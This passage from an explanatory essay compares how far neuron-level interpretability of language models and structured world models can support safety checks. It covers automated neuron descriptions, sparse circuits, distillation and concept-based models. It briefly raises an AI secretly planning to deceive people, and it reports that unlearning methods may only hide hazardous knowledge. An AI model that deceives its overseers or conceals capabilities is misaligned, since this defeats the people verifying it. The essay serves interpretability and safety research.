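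Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures arise because neurons gain related functions as they develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on counting choices, such as whether to include weak activations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports research at Anthropic on what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But the same neuron could still serve unrelated purposes at different times. For example, one neuron adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. An automated description of what activates this neuron didn't mention John, so a reader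 who relied on it would have missed that the neuron adds that word.

Automated descriptions matter because no team of people could label every neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each one they studied. Using only a neuron's description, another language model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The result is impressive, but random text makes the test fairly easy, because a description as broad as "American places" might do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado.

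A convincing description of a network can also be meaningless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives and reporting its uncertainty.

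Most of this evidence comes from models whose weights are public. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the methods to transfer to the leading companies' own models, but notes that outsiders can't tell whether they do because those models' designs are secret.

### Between the two

Some developers try to make the network itself easier to read. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small transformers trained with nearly all the weights set to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they could isolate and explain the few neurons and connections responsible. But sparser models were less capable, and the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models readable.

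Another option is to train a network around named concepts. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo 2024, updated March 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model from Adebayo's company, Guide Labs. The company says the model divides every prediction into contributions from about 33,000 concepts learned from labelled text, 100,000 concepts it discovered, and a remainder. The company also says the model performs about as well as models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data. Even if these claims are right, the discovered concepts still need names, and the remainder could carry information that no concept describes, like the leakage in smaller concept models.

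Developers can also train a readable model to imitate a network, which is called distillation. Osbert Bastani, whose decision trees came up in the debate about Wentworth's post, did this with two colleagues in 2018. They distilled a game-playing network into a decision tree and proved that the tree would never lose a toy version of Pong. However, the proof applies only to the tree. If people kept using the network, a tree that matched it 99.9% of the time could still miss the rare behaviour that mattered most.

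### How they compare

People can use a structured world model to predict what would happen if a system acted in a certain way, which a safety proof requires. The neuron labels in an interpreted network describe what the system responds to and what it adds to its output, but there may not be a coherent world model behind them. Adebayo describes a transformer trained on Manhattan taxi rides that gave nearly perfect directions, although the street map that researchers reconstructed from it was full of impossible roads. However, even a perfect model of Manhattan wouldn't reveal whether an AI that used it was planning to deceive anyone, so people would still have to look inside the AI to find out.

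Most published measurements come from different tasks, so they give only a rough comparison. For grounding, though, Andreoni and colleagues compared both kinds of model on the same grid games, and the neural world model represented the current picture as well as their system with named variables did. But to read the neural model, they needed a probe trained on the true contents of each cell. People interpreting a language model rarely have true values like these, so they have more difficulty checking whether a label is right.

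How easily people can trace an answer depends largely on how many parts of the model contribute to it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a behaviour. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of their model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

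Many neurons can still remain after this simplification. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 for each token (a word or part of one), and the largest needed about 286,000. At a minute per neuron, a person would need more than two working years to read the largest model's neurons for one token, though a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer. Structured models can also involve long calculations, but a reader can at least watch any of AXIOM's simulated steps on a screen.

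Tigges and colleagues also measured something close to simulatability. A language model used a neuron's description to estimate its activity word by word. Replacing the real activity with these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. This result covers strong activations of one neuron at a time, and a machine made the predictions. People's guesses about falling blocks agreed well with a noisy physics engine, but the situation was familiar and involved ten blocks. Neither result shows that a person could predict a large model as a whole.

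Editing is easier when a rule exists in one place. Andreoni and colleagues changed how a door worked without retraining their encoder. In language models, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons can be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods can. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it. Deleting an entry from a knowledge base may also leave a conclusion in place, but in a system like SNOMED CT, software can check whether the remaining entries still imply it.

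Neural networks are far more capable than structured world models. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. PoE-World, one of the more successful systems that learn readable programs, lost at Pong.

In the scheme proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, the network can do the work while the structured model is used only to check it, so the model doesn't have to match the network's abilities. The model needs just enough detail to express the specification and cover the outcomes that matter. That means a few speeds and distances for the delivery robot, but for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, it could mean modelling the user's health, their circumstances and what they would do with the answer.
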